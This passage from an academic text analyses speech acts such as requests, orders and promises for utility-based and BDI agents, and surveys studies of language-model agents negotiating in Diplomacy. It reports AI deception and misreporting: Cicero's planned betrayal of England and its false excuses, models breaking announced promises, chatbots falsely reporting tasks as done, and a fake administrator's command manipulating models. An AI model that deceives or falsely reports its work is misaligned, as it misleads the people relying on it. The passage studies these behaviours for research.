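Gmytrasiewicz leaves queries out of the set of messages, but an agent can come close to asking with the messages it has. If it reports a probability of 0.5 for each door, a partner that knows the agent's payoffs can work out that an answer would be worth 20 to the agent. A helpful partner will answer. But the same report might be a warning not to rely on the agent's judgement, and a partner that isn't helpful can ignore it. A real question makes clear that the speaker is trying to get an answer. A witness in court has a duty to answer, and the value of the information to the court doesn't explain that duty.

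### Requests as evidence of what someone wants

A utility-based hearer can treat a request as evidence about the speaker's goals, in the same way that it treats an assertion as evidence about the world. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents CLIPS, a system that combines what a person says with what they do. In outline, it reasons by

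P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal, actions).

It finds the second factor by working out how someone with each goal would plan, and uses a language model to estimate how likely that person would be to say those words. Suppose the loader says "Bring me the other pallet" while driving towards dock 3. The words may fit several pallets, but the movement suggests one due at that dock. On tasks in a grid of doors and keys and in a simulated home, CLIPS identified goals much more accurately than systems that followed instructions literally or used only actions. Its inferences also correlated strongly with people's judgments.

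In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), the evidence also includes earlier behaviour. A household robot receives a few recordings or logs of past activity and an instruction such as "Prepare an apple", which leaves open how the person likes their apples. It must find the single most probable preference that bears on the instruction, then choose the most probable action given that preference.

A utility-based agent would act slightly differently, because the most probable preference isn't always the best one to act on. Suppose the person has a 60% chance of wanting the apple sliced and a 40% chance of wanting it whole. Getting it right is worth 10. Slicing an apple that should have stayed whole is worth 0, but leaving whole an apple that should have been sliced is worth 6, because somebody can still slice it. Slicing then has an expected utility of 6, and leaving the apple whole has 7.6. The agent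 should therefore leave it whole, even though the person probably wants it sliced. It could also ask, and by the formula for questions a reliable answer would be worth 10 − 7.6 = 2.4.

These calculations are only as reliable as the hearer's estimates of what the speaker wants. Ford and colleagues (2026) found that language models' estimates of people's preferences fitted no single utility function, which suggests that such estimates can be unreliable.

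### Orders, and the right to refuse

Evidence about a speaker's preferences doesn't distinguish a request from an order. Suppose the carrier and the shift manager each tell the loader to clear dock 3, and both want it equally. Their messages are equally good evidence of what they want, but the loader is allowed to refuse only the carrier.

A hearer may even have to do something the speaker doesn't want done. If the manager passes on an order from head office to clear the dock and makes it plain that she thinks the order is foolish, the loader learns that she would rather not have the dock cleared, but it still has to clear it. Conversely, the loader might see from the carrier's movements that the carrier needs more room. That gives the loader the same information as a request would, but the carrier hasn't asked for anything, so the loader has no request to refuse.

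A designer can add the missing facts to the model, using state variables for who has authority over whom and which orders are in force. An order from the manager changes the loader's state from "free" to "under order", and ignoring it then has consequences. A request from the carrier leaves the loader free to refuse without giving the carrier grounds for complaint. This extends the utility-maximising model, since the loader still chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

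With this design, the loader obeys when obeying has higher utility than disobeying. Some designers will want an order to make the loader stop comparing the ordered task with other work. The order would then work like Bratman's compatibility filter, and adding such a filter would mean redesigning the loader.

The right to refuse creates the opposite problem for an agent whose utility function rewards it for giving people what they want. Such an agent has a reason to grant every request, in proportion to how much the speaker wants it. It will refuse only if something else is worth more, so it can't refuse just because it would rather not. Its designer can correct this by giving weight to the agent's own work or its owner's, but the requests contain no information about how large that weight should be.

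### When it pays to keep a promise

Some announcements about the future need no enforcement. In Dean's example, villagers can hunt successfully only if everybody takes part. Success is worth 1 to each villager, and each has a private cost of hunting, which may be more than 1. Without communication, nobody hunts in equilibrium. If they can first say "yes" or "no", there is an equilibrium in which those with a cost of 1 or less say "yes", and everyone hunts if all say "yes". With two villagers and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.25, they hunt 64% of the time. Villagers who say "yes" keep to it because hunting is their best choice once everyone has agreed.

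Promises are most useful when the speaker may later be tempted to break them. Suppose that breaking a promise would gain the carrier G, that others would find out with probability *d*, and that they would then impose an immediate penalty K and never believe the carrier again. If being believed is worth V a day, and each day counts for γ times as much as the one before, keeping the promise pays when

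G ≤ *d* × (K + γV / (1 − γ)).

Say the better job at eleven is worth 6 more than the delivery, there is no immediate penalty, and being believed is worth 1 a day:

| Situation | Expected cost of breaking the promise | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, and others are sure to find out | 9 | Keep it |
| γ = 0.8, and others are sure to find out | 4 | Break it |
| γ = 0.9, with a 50% chance that others find out | 4.5 | Break it |
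| The carrier's last day in the warehouse | 0 | Break it |

If everybody knows which day is the last, nobody will believe a promise made that day. The carrier then has no reputation to protect the day before, so nobody will believe its promises that day either, and so on back to the first day. Uncertainty about the carrier can prevent this. If the loader thinks the carrier might be an agent that always keeps its word, the carrier gains by acting like one until close to the end.

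This analysis can distinguish a promise from a forecast, even when they have the same content. Suppose the loader forgives a carrier whose forecast turns out wrong, but never again believes one that breaks a promise. In the first situation in the table, promising raises the penalty for failing to deliver from 0 to 9, so the loader can be more confident that the pallet will come. The promise changes the loader's belief by changing the carrier's incentives. To use this in a communicative POMDP, the designer has to label some messages as promises and make later rewards depend on them, which again extends the model.

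### What language models do with announcements

Experiments with language models show that the effect of an announcement depends heavily on what everyone takes it to be. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models into six one-off games and instructed them to maximise their payoff. They told each model what it had "publicly announced", and the model then chose an action. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning this in their reasoning. They broke their word 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense, and 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group.

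These figures are weak evidence about promising. The experimenters assigned the announcements, and breaking them led to no later loss, so G was often positive and the right-hand side of the condition was always zero. If anything, an agent that cared only about payoffs would have taken more of the selfish opportunities.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let groups of five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split the bill equally, so that each gains by ordering the expensive dish but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. In groups made up of a single model, the three models behaved very differently:

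| Model | How often it broke its word | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% in the first round, 6% in the second, then 12–28% | Trust between the agents rose |
| GPT-5.2 | 90–100% in every round | All ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% overall | Nearly all announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each |

Claude's change fits the idea that repeated play encourages honesty, though GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that repetition alone doesn't guarantee it. Llama's result is the most instructive about promises, because its announcements were excellent evidence of what it would do even though it broke almost all of them. A hearer that expected the opposite of each announcement would have been right 98.4% of the time. When the experimenters mixed different models in one group, some models treated announcements as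 binding and others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted all ten rounds.

### Does the hearer have a claim?

The condition for keeping a promise specifies when breaking it would leave the speaker worse off. Many people would object that this leaves out the hearer's claim to have the promise kept. If the carrier takes the better job on its last day, it chooses correctly under the condition, but the loader can still complain that the carrier owed it a delivery. The loader has this complaint even if it never finds out why the pallet didn't come.

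A claim can also exist when nobody's beliefs have changed, as with Bianca's offer to sell a camera that nobody expected her to supply. And if the loader releases the carrier from its promise, the carrier no longer owes the delivery, even if both still expect it to bring the pallet. Since claims and expectations can each exist without the other, a promise can't be just a change in belief about what the speaker will do.

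Defenders of utility-based agents can best reply that claims can be states of the world, like the states of the pallet commitment. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) represents a promise as a similar record of who owes what to whom, what would release the debtor, and the time allowed. A carrier can take such a promise into account without changing how it chooses.

Tang and colleagues use the record to study a fault that neither belief nor reputation captures well. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" often can't, because it won't run again until the user writes. Searle's conditions for promising include being able to do what one promises, and anyone who knows a chatbot's tools can check this without knowing what it believes. Tang and colleagues tested models on 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. With no tools and no information about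 how they would run, four small open-weight models made empty promises or falsely reported the task as done in 45.9% of their replies. The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.

Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote cut their failures nearly in half when they had no way to do the task, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. All the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool that would have set it. Correct beliefs about its own abilities can stop an agent from promising something it can't do, but to keep a promise it is able to keep, this kind of agent also has to act while it is still running.

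The record establishes what the carrier owes, but not how much weight the carrier should give that obligation. A good enough offer can outweigh any finite penalty for default, but an infinite penalty would make the carrier deliver its pallet even if somebody were lying injured in aisle 4. People usually accept an emergency as a reason to break a promise, but not a job that pays much more, so neither kind of penalty matches how they treat promises.

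A utility function can represent this by treating "broke a promise to help someone" and "broke a promise for money" as different outcomes with different penalties, the same kind of redescription that made sense of the guest and the last large apple. Handling the promise this way is still an extension, but the designer has to decide in advance which reasons count. If the carrier must instead be able to defend its reason to the loader, and give way when it can't, the designer has adopted Habermas's standard and the change is a redesign.

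### Appointments and other declarations

A manager who says "Carrier 7 is now in charge of dock 3" puts Carrier 7 in charge by saying so. Changing beliefs is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Carrier 7 is in charge even if it was recharging and missed the announcement. If a visitor with no authority had said the same words, Carrier 7 would not be in charge, even if every robot in the building believed it was.

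Gmytrasiewicz's model can't represent this as it stands, because its messages don't affect the physical state. The designer has to replace the transition function T(*s*, *a*, *s*′) with T(*s*, *a*, *m*, *s*′), where *m* is the message, so that messages can change the state as well. The message then changes the value of "in charge of dock 3" to Carrier 7 if the manager sends it, but changes nothing if a visitor does. The new value affects what later messages can do, such as whether Carrier 7 can reserve the dock or order another robot away from it.

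Being in charge can be treated as a state of the world, even if it exists only as long as people accept it. In some warehouses, it is an entry in a database that controls which robot the dock gates will open for, and that is as physical as the position of a pallet. In others, it may depend entirely on what people accept. Even then, a declaration does more than change many people's beliefs, because a whole committee can be wrong about who its chairman is if somebody miscounted the votes. The members accept the rule that the winner of the vote becomes chairman, and that rule and the actual count together determine who the chairman is. The designer can write such rules into the transition function and let each agent be uncertain about the result.

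All of this only adds states and transitions, so it is an extension. But an MDP has a fixed set of states, so the designer has to know the institution beforehand. If the robots' owners create a new post of dock steward, with powers that no robot had before, the model has no variable for it. A designer can add one, which is another extension. An agent that could add the variable itself after hearing the announcement would need rules for revising its model as well as rules for choosing actions within it, and that would be a redesign.

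| Act | What a utility-based agent needs | Degree of change |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | A model of which speakers would want the hearer to believe the message | Extension |
| Question | The value of an answer, given how reliable and sincere it is likely to be | Extension |
| Request | A way to infer goals from words and actions, and a state in which the hearer is free to refuse | Extension |
| Order | States for authority and for orders in force | Extension, but a redesign if orders keep options out of deliberation |
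| Promise | Later costs for breaking it, and a record of who owes what to whom | Extension, but a redesign if the speaker must be able to defend a breach |
| Thanks, insults and other expressives | A model of how the remark changes what the hearer believes about both parties | Extension |
| Declaration | Institutional states that messages from the right speaker can change | Extension, but a redesign if the agent must add new institutions to its own model |

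## Must language be built on top of a planning agent?

The extensions described so far all start with an agent that chooses actions and then give it things to say. BDI designers work in the same order, adding message types to an agent that already has plans. Developers of language-model agents reverse this order, first training a network to predict text, including many questions, promises and excuses, and only later giving it tools, a memory and tasks. If the resulting agent speaks well, its designer may not have needed to specify utilities or intentions.

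### Cicero's planner and its language model

Meta's Cicero (2022) combines the two approaches, and its parts are easy to tell apart. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Nothing obliges them to do what they said they would. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Cicero writes a message in four steps:

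1. A planner predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and looks for Cicero's best response.
2. The planner then considers the moves that the recipient of the message is likely to make, and picks the one that would help Cicero most. Cicero's planned moves and this hoped-for move together form an "intent".
3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages that fit the intent.
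4. Filters discard candidates that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would lower the expected value of Cicero's plan.

The planner recalculates whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the last moves it calculated.

To teach the language model to follow intents, Bakhtin and colleagues needed messages paired with the plans behind them. They had nearly 13 million messages from online games, but no record of what the players had been planning. The players' actual moves were a poor substitute, because players lie and change their minds. So they trained another model to predict moves from conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth, and used its predictions in place of the missing plans. Experts then rated unfiltered messages in 126 game situations:

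| What the language model was given | Fits the board | Fits Cicero's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Adding the intent cut the share of messages that didn't fit the plan from 17% to 7%.

Cicero does not try to classify other players' messages as honest or deceptive. In simplified form, it predicts that a player will make move *a* with probability

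π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ),

where τ(*a*) is how likely a person would be to make that move after the same conversation, Q(*a*) is the move's estimated value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose England promises to withdraw a fleet, and people who say this do it 80% of the time. If attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England than withdrawing, the predicted chance of withdrawal is 60% with λ = 0.1 and 35% with λ = 0.05. This is the softmax from Gmytrasiewicz's model with human behaviour as its starting point. Cicero chooses its own moves by a similar trade-off, but with a weaker pull towards what people would do.

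Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who didn't know they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero's planner is close to a utility-based agent, but Cicero does not choose its messages as Gmytrasiewicz's speaker would. The language model generates messages a person might send, and the planner can only steer the model and reject its output. Cicero is therefore a redesign rather than an extension. Its intents are also not intentions in Bratman's sense, because the planner can replace them after every message.

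### How honest was Cicero?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined its games in *AI Deception* and disagreed. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England against any such invasion. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero was offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault, and falsely said that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

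Cicero's design allows both the remark about a girlfriend and the promise to defend England if somebody attacks. Intents contain only moves, so the remark can't contradict one. The promise is conditional, which makes it harder to check against a list of moves, especially as the planner supplies only the moves for the current turn and a model that imitates human players supplies the later ones. Park and colleagues call the deception premeditated because the agreement with Germany came before the promise. Cicero had no stored intention to deceive, only a record of its conversation with Germany and a planner that kept recalculating.

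The filters also caused a less obvious kind of dishonesty, which Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). When Cicero planned to attack a player, the language model produced honest messages about the attack. The value filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero said nothing. If Cicero had only annoyed an ally, it would often start the next turn by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time, presumably because people in its training data said this after a silence. The excuse usually worked the first time. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, even though its designers aimed for honesty.

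*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this sort of thing happened. The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered their planned moves so a program could compare plans, messages and final moves. They also marked which messages they thought were lies.

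| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages containing a commitment that the sender broke | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke fewer commitments. Their suspicions are weak evidence of deception, since they knew a computer was playing and were poor at spotting lies. They admitted telling other humans 45 lies, and the recipients caught five. But the low rate of broken commitments doesn't refute Park and colleagues. About half of the cases flagged by the program that looked for broken commitments were false alarms, and it could detect only broken promises about particular moves. It would have missed cases where Cicero betrayed an alliance or kept quiet to its own advantage.

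Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Its skill seems to have been mostly tactical. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards winning), and the true effect may have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Strong results in a game that involves negotiation are therefore poor evidence of skill at negotiating.

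### Negotiating without a planner

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had ordinary language models play Diplomacy with no separate planner and no training on the game. Their program describes the board in words, lists the legal moves, and gives each model a private diary and a record of its relations with the other powers. The model writes the messages and chooses the moves. Even fairly small models, with 24 billion parameters, could finish a game.

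Much of these agents' strategy came from their instructions. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to urge attack, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that left a unit in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, a similar model, won nine games out of ten with the new prompt, up from three out of ten.

To see whether models kept their word, they used two copies of GPT-4o as judges. One picked out the promises in a model's messages, and the other checked them against the model's next orders. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. (Cicero's 0.76% is a share of all messages, so the figures aren't comparable.) The rate depended heavily on what the model had promised:

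| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of the way | 25% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| Not to attack, or to help defend | 34% | 19% | 49% | 29% |
| To join an attack | 62% | 60% | 62% | 78% |
| To support another player's unit | 74% | 66% | 72% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that demand little of them and break those that would limit their freedom. But a model can keep a promise to stay out of the way by doing nothing, while supporting another unit requires a specific, correctly written order. The models often got support orders wrong, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. The judges were also fallible, agreeing on only 84% of a sample of 50 messages.

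In the two-player war game *Age of LLM*, some offers are binding once the other side accepts them. *Age of LLM* (2026) counted 1,804 free messages between models, but only one of 14 peace offers and three of 46 ceasefire offers succeeded. Peace gives each side one point and a win gives three, so if losing is worth nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one in three. Both sides can have such a chance at once, so the refusals don't show that the models negotiated badly.

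Prompts can also specify how seriously models should take what others say. The instructions in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describe messages as strategic tools for influencing behaviour and warn that the other player may not follow through. Models that treat announcements as cheap talk in such a game are partly following instructions, so they may behave differently when somebody asks them for a real commitment.

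### Tracking beliefs and recognising insincerity

A negotiator also has to keep track of who knows what. Cicero's designers built this in. When it plans an attack with an ally, it predicts the victim's moves from its own conversation with the victim, so it doesn't assume that the victim knows about the attack. A language model with no planner has to infer who knows what from the text. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of 98 papers, describes several projects that try to make models do this. In one, a teacher model estimates what a student believes and adapts its explanations to those beliefs. An early project that simply asked models about other people's beliefs mostly revealed their limitations. Zheng and colleagues' results on Moore's sentence suggest that models still fell short at this in 2026.

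Duffy and colleagues tested how easily one model could manipulate others. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations by a particular method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved little. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. A model that obeyed this command accepted an order from a sender with no authority to give it. An AgentSpeak programmer would use the SocAcc function to block such messages. The experiment tested only one small model as the target, and nobody had warned it about manipulation.

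Another way to detect insincerity is to ask what the speaker would gain by it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model to flag Diplomacy proposals that are likely to be deceptive. Gmytrasiewicz's listener reasoned in the same way, and the reasoning is now used to check messages in ordinary language.

### Putting beliefs and intentions around a language model

Half of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed use language models. In total, 81 use machine learning to represent an agent's beliefs or plan its actions, while only seven deal with revising beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini think this is because designers want to verify steps like revision, which is difficult with opaque models. They also warn against "eliminativism", the tendency to treat concepts such as belief and intention as unnecessary once a model performs well without them.

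The best-documented combination of a BDI agent and a language model is ChatBDI, in which the agent makes the decisions and the language model acts as its interpreter. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) describes the BDI agent as an "intentional brain" for the language model. When a person types a message, ChatBDI searches the agent's beliefs and plans for the term closest in meaning. The language model then identifies the speech act and writes a message in KQML, an agent message language from the 1990s. The agent handles this like a message from any other agent, and the language model translates the agent's reply. In one demonstration, a person joined an auction between existing software agents and won with a second bid, although nobody had written those agents to deal with people.

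Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, tested the translation into KQML on sentences from ten subject areas, using small models that run on a laptop:

| Step | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the closest term in the agent's program | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Identify the speech act | 63.6% | Over 90% |
| Write the exact content | 25.2% | 45% |

The models got both the speech act and the content right only 17.5% of the time. Many errors in identifying the act involved indirect speech, such as questions phrased as statements or a sentence that used "tell" to ask for information. Some errors in content were only wrong capitals or quotation marks, which a simple program could correct. Larger models would probably do better, but the agent can act only on the translation it receives, so every translation error becomes an error in its beliefs or goals.

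Other designs divide the work differently. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which the agent stores its beliefs as ordinary sentences and a language model checks whether they imply the conditions for using a plan. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) have a language model write new plans for an AgentSpeak agent, which normally has only the plans its programmer supplied, and compare the quality of plans from different models. Zuppiroli and colleagues provide a vocabulary for recording when an agent held a belief or intention, what justified it and which desire it served. One of their experiments tests whether this vocabulary helps a language model detect inconsistencies.

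Walker, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Conv-BDI*, add three things to beliefs, desires and intentions: a purpose, which determines the desires an agent may have; guidelines, which limit how it pursues them; and a fuller account of its actions, including what it says. Their example is a medical assistant whose patient phones for test results. The assistant believes the results show a serious condition. It wants to keep the patient informed and to prevent unnecessary distress, but a guideline allows it to deliver sensitive news only when a human is involved. It therefore intends to have a doctor break the news. When the patient asks whether the results are serious, the assistant says that the doctor will explain, and offers an appointment.

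If the assistant's beliefs and guidelines were recorded separately, an inspector could see that it knew the answer and which guideline stopped it from answering. But Conv-BDI is a conceptual framework rather than a tested system, and it also covers agents whose beliefs are spread through a language model's parameters and whose guidelines are sentences in a prompt. For those agents, the framework helps a designer describe the system without adding anything an inspector could examine.

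*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) sets a stricter requirement. A language model may propose beliefs and plans, but the surrounding program must adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. Suppose a language model runs the carrier and proposes to promise a delivery by noon. An adoption filter would check the battery and the aisles before storing the delivery as an intention. A monitor would detect a spill on the route, and a reconsideration policy would determine whether to drop the delivery for a better job at eleven. The program could also check that every promise the model sends matches a stored intention. That would catch the fault Tang and colleagues found, where models promised reminders without setting them.

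### What can be learned and what has to be specified

The models in Duffy and colleagues' games formed alliances, made offers and sometimes kept their promises, though nobody had given them a definition of promising or a formula for predicting other players. Current agent protocols also leave the interpretation of messages to the model. An agent can therefore learn to take part in such conversations without a designer first specifying its utilities or intentions. This doesn't show that language could have developed without planning, because the models learned from text written by people who plan.

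Reliability takes more than the ability to make a promise, and it has at least two parts. An agent's message should match what it plans when it sends it, and the agent should then stick to the plan unless it has a good reason not to. Cicero's intents helped its messages match its plan, more than halving the share that didn't fit. They did nothing to make it stick to the plan, because the planner could replace an intent a moment later. That would need something like Rao and Georgeff's commitment rules, or a large enough penalty for changing course.

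A diary like the one in Duffy and colleagues' program lets the model write down its promises and reread them before it moves, but no rule makes the model follow what it wrote. Adding such a rule would be a redesign, whereas the diary is only an extension. The rule would plausibly reduce broken promises, but none of these experiments ran the same language model on the same task with and without one. The argument that explicit intentions make agents more reliable therefore still depends mainly on how the designs work rather than on measured results.

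Inspection is a stronger reason to build language on top of a planning agent. Wongkamjan and colleagues could compare Cicero's messages with its recorded plans, while Duffy and colleagues had to guess from a model's orders whether it had changed its mind, made a mistake or never meant to keep its promise. A language model can keep a diary, but an entry is less useful to an inspector than a recorded plan that the agent carries out, because the model might write "support Germany" and then choose its orders for other reasons.

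### Does a language model assert or promise anything?

Good results on all these tests wouldn't settle whether an agent really asserts or promises anything. Gatti and colleagues write that language models aren't speakers, because they lack goals and intentions. Walker and colleagues cite a similar view, that the models lack illocutionary intent, which they describe as communicating in the expectation of changing something in the world. By that description, Cicero comes closer to having illocutionary intent than a plain language model does, since it estimates how each candidate message would affect its prospects before sending it. But expecting an effect is closer to what Austin called the perlocutionary side of speech, and a person can make a promise without caring what effect it has.

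Whether a model can lie depends partly on whether it has beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A false statement may therefore be a lie, a line in a story or the expression of a belief that lasts for only one conversation. On a representational view of belief, a model believes something only if some internal structure represents it. On Dennett's view, it is enough that attributing the belief to the model makes sense of its behaviour. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. That definition suits a regulator, who needs to know whether people are being misled, but a system can meet it without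 saying anything it disbelieves.

On Singh's account, a promise needs no particular state of mind, so a language model's message can create a commitment if the rules of the setting provide for it. Those rules must also determine who owes what was promised. If a model acting as a company's agent promises a customer a delivery, the company may well owe the delivery, and the model need not be a promiser.

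Habermas also requires a speaker to be ready to defend what it says with reasons. In one game that Park and colleagues describe, Cicero, playing as Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. That is a relevant reason, and a person might have accepted it. But the planner passed only moves to the language model, so the language model could have given the same answer whatever the planner had predicted. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this design limited their control over Cicero's explanations.
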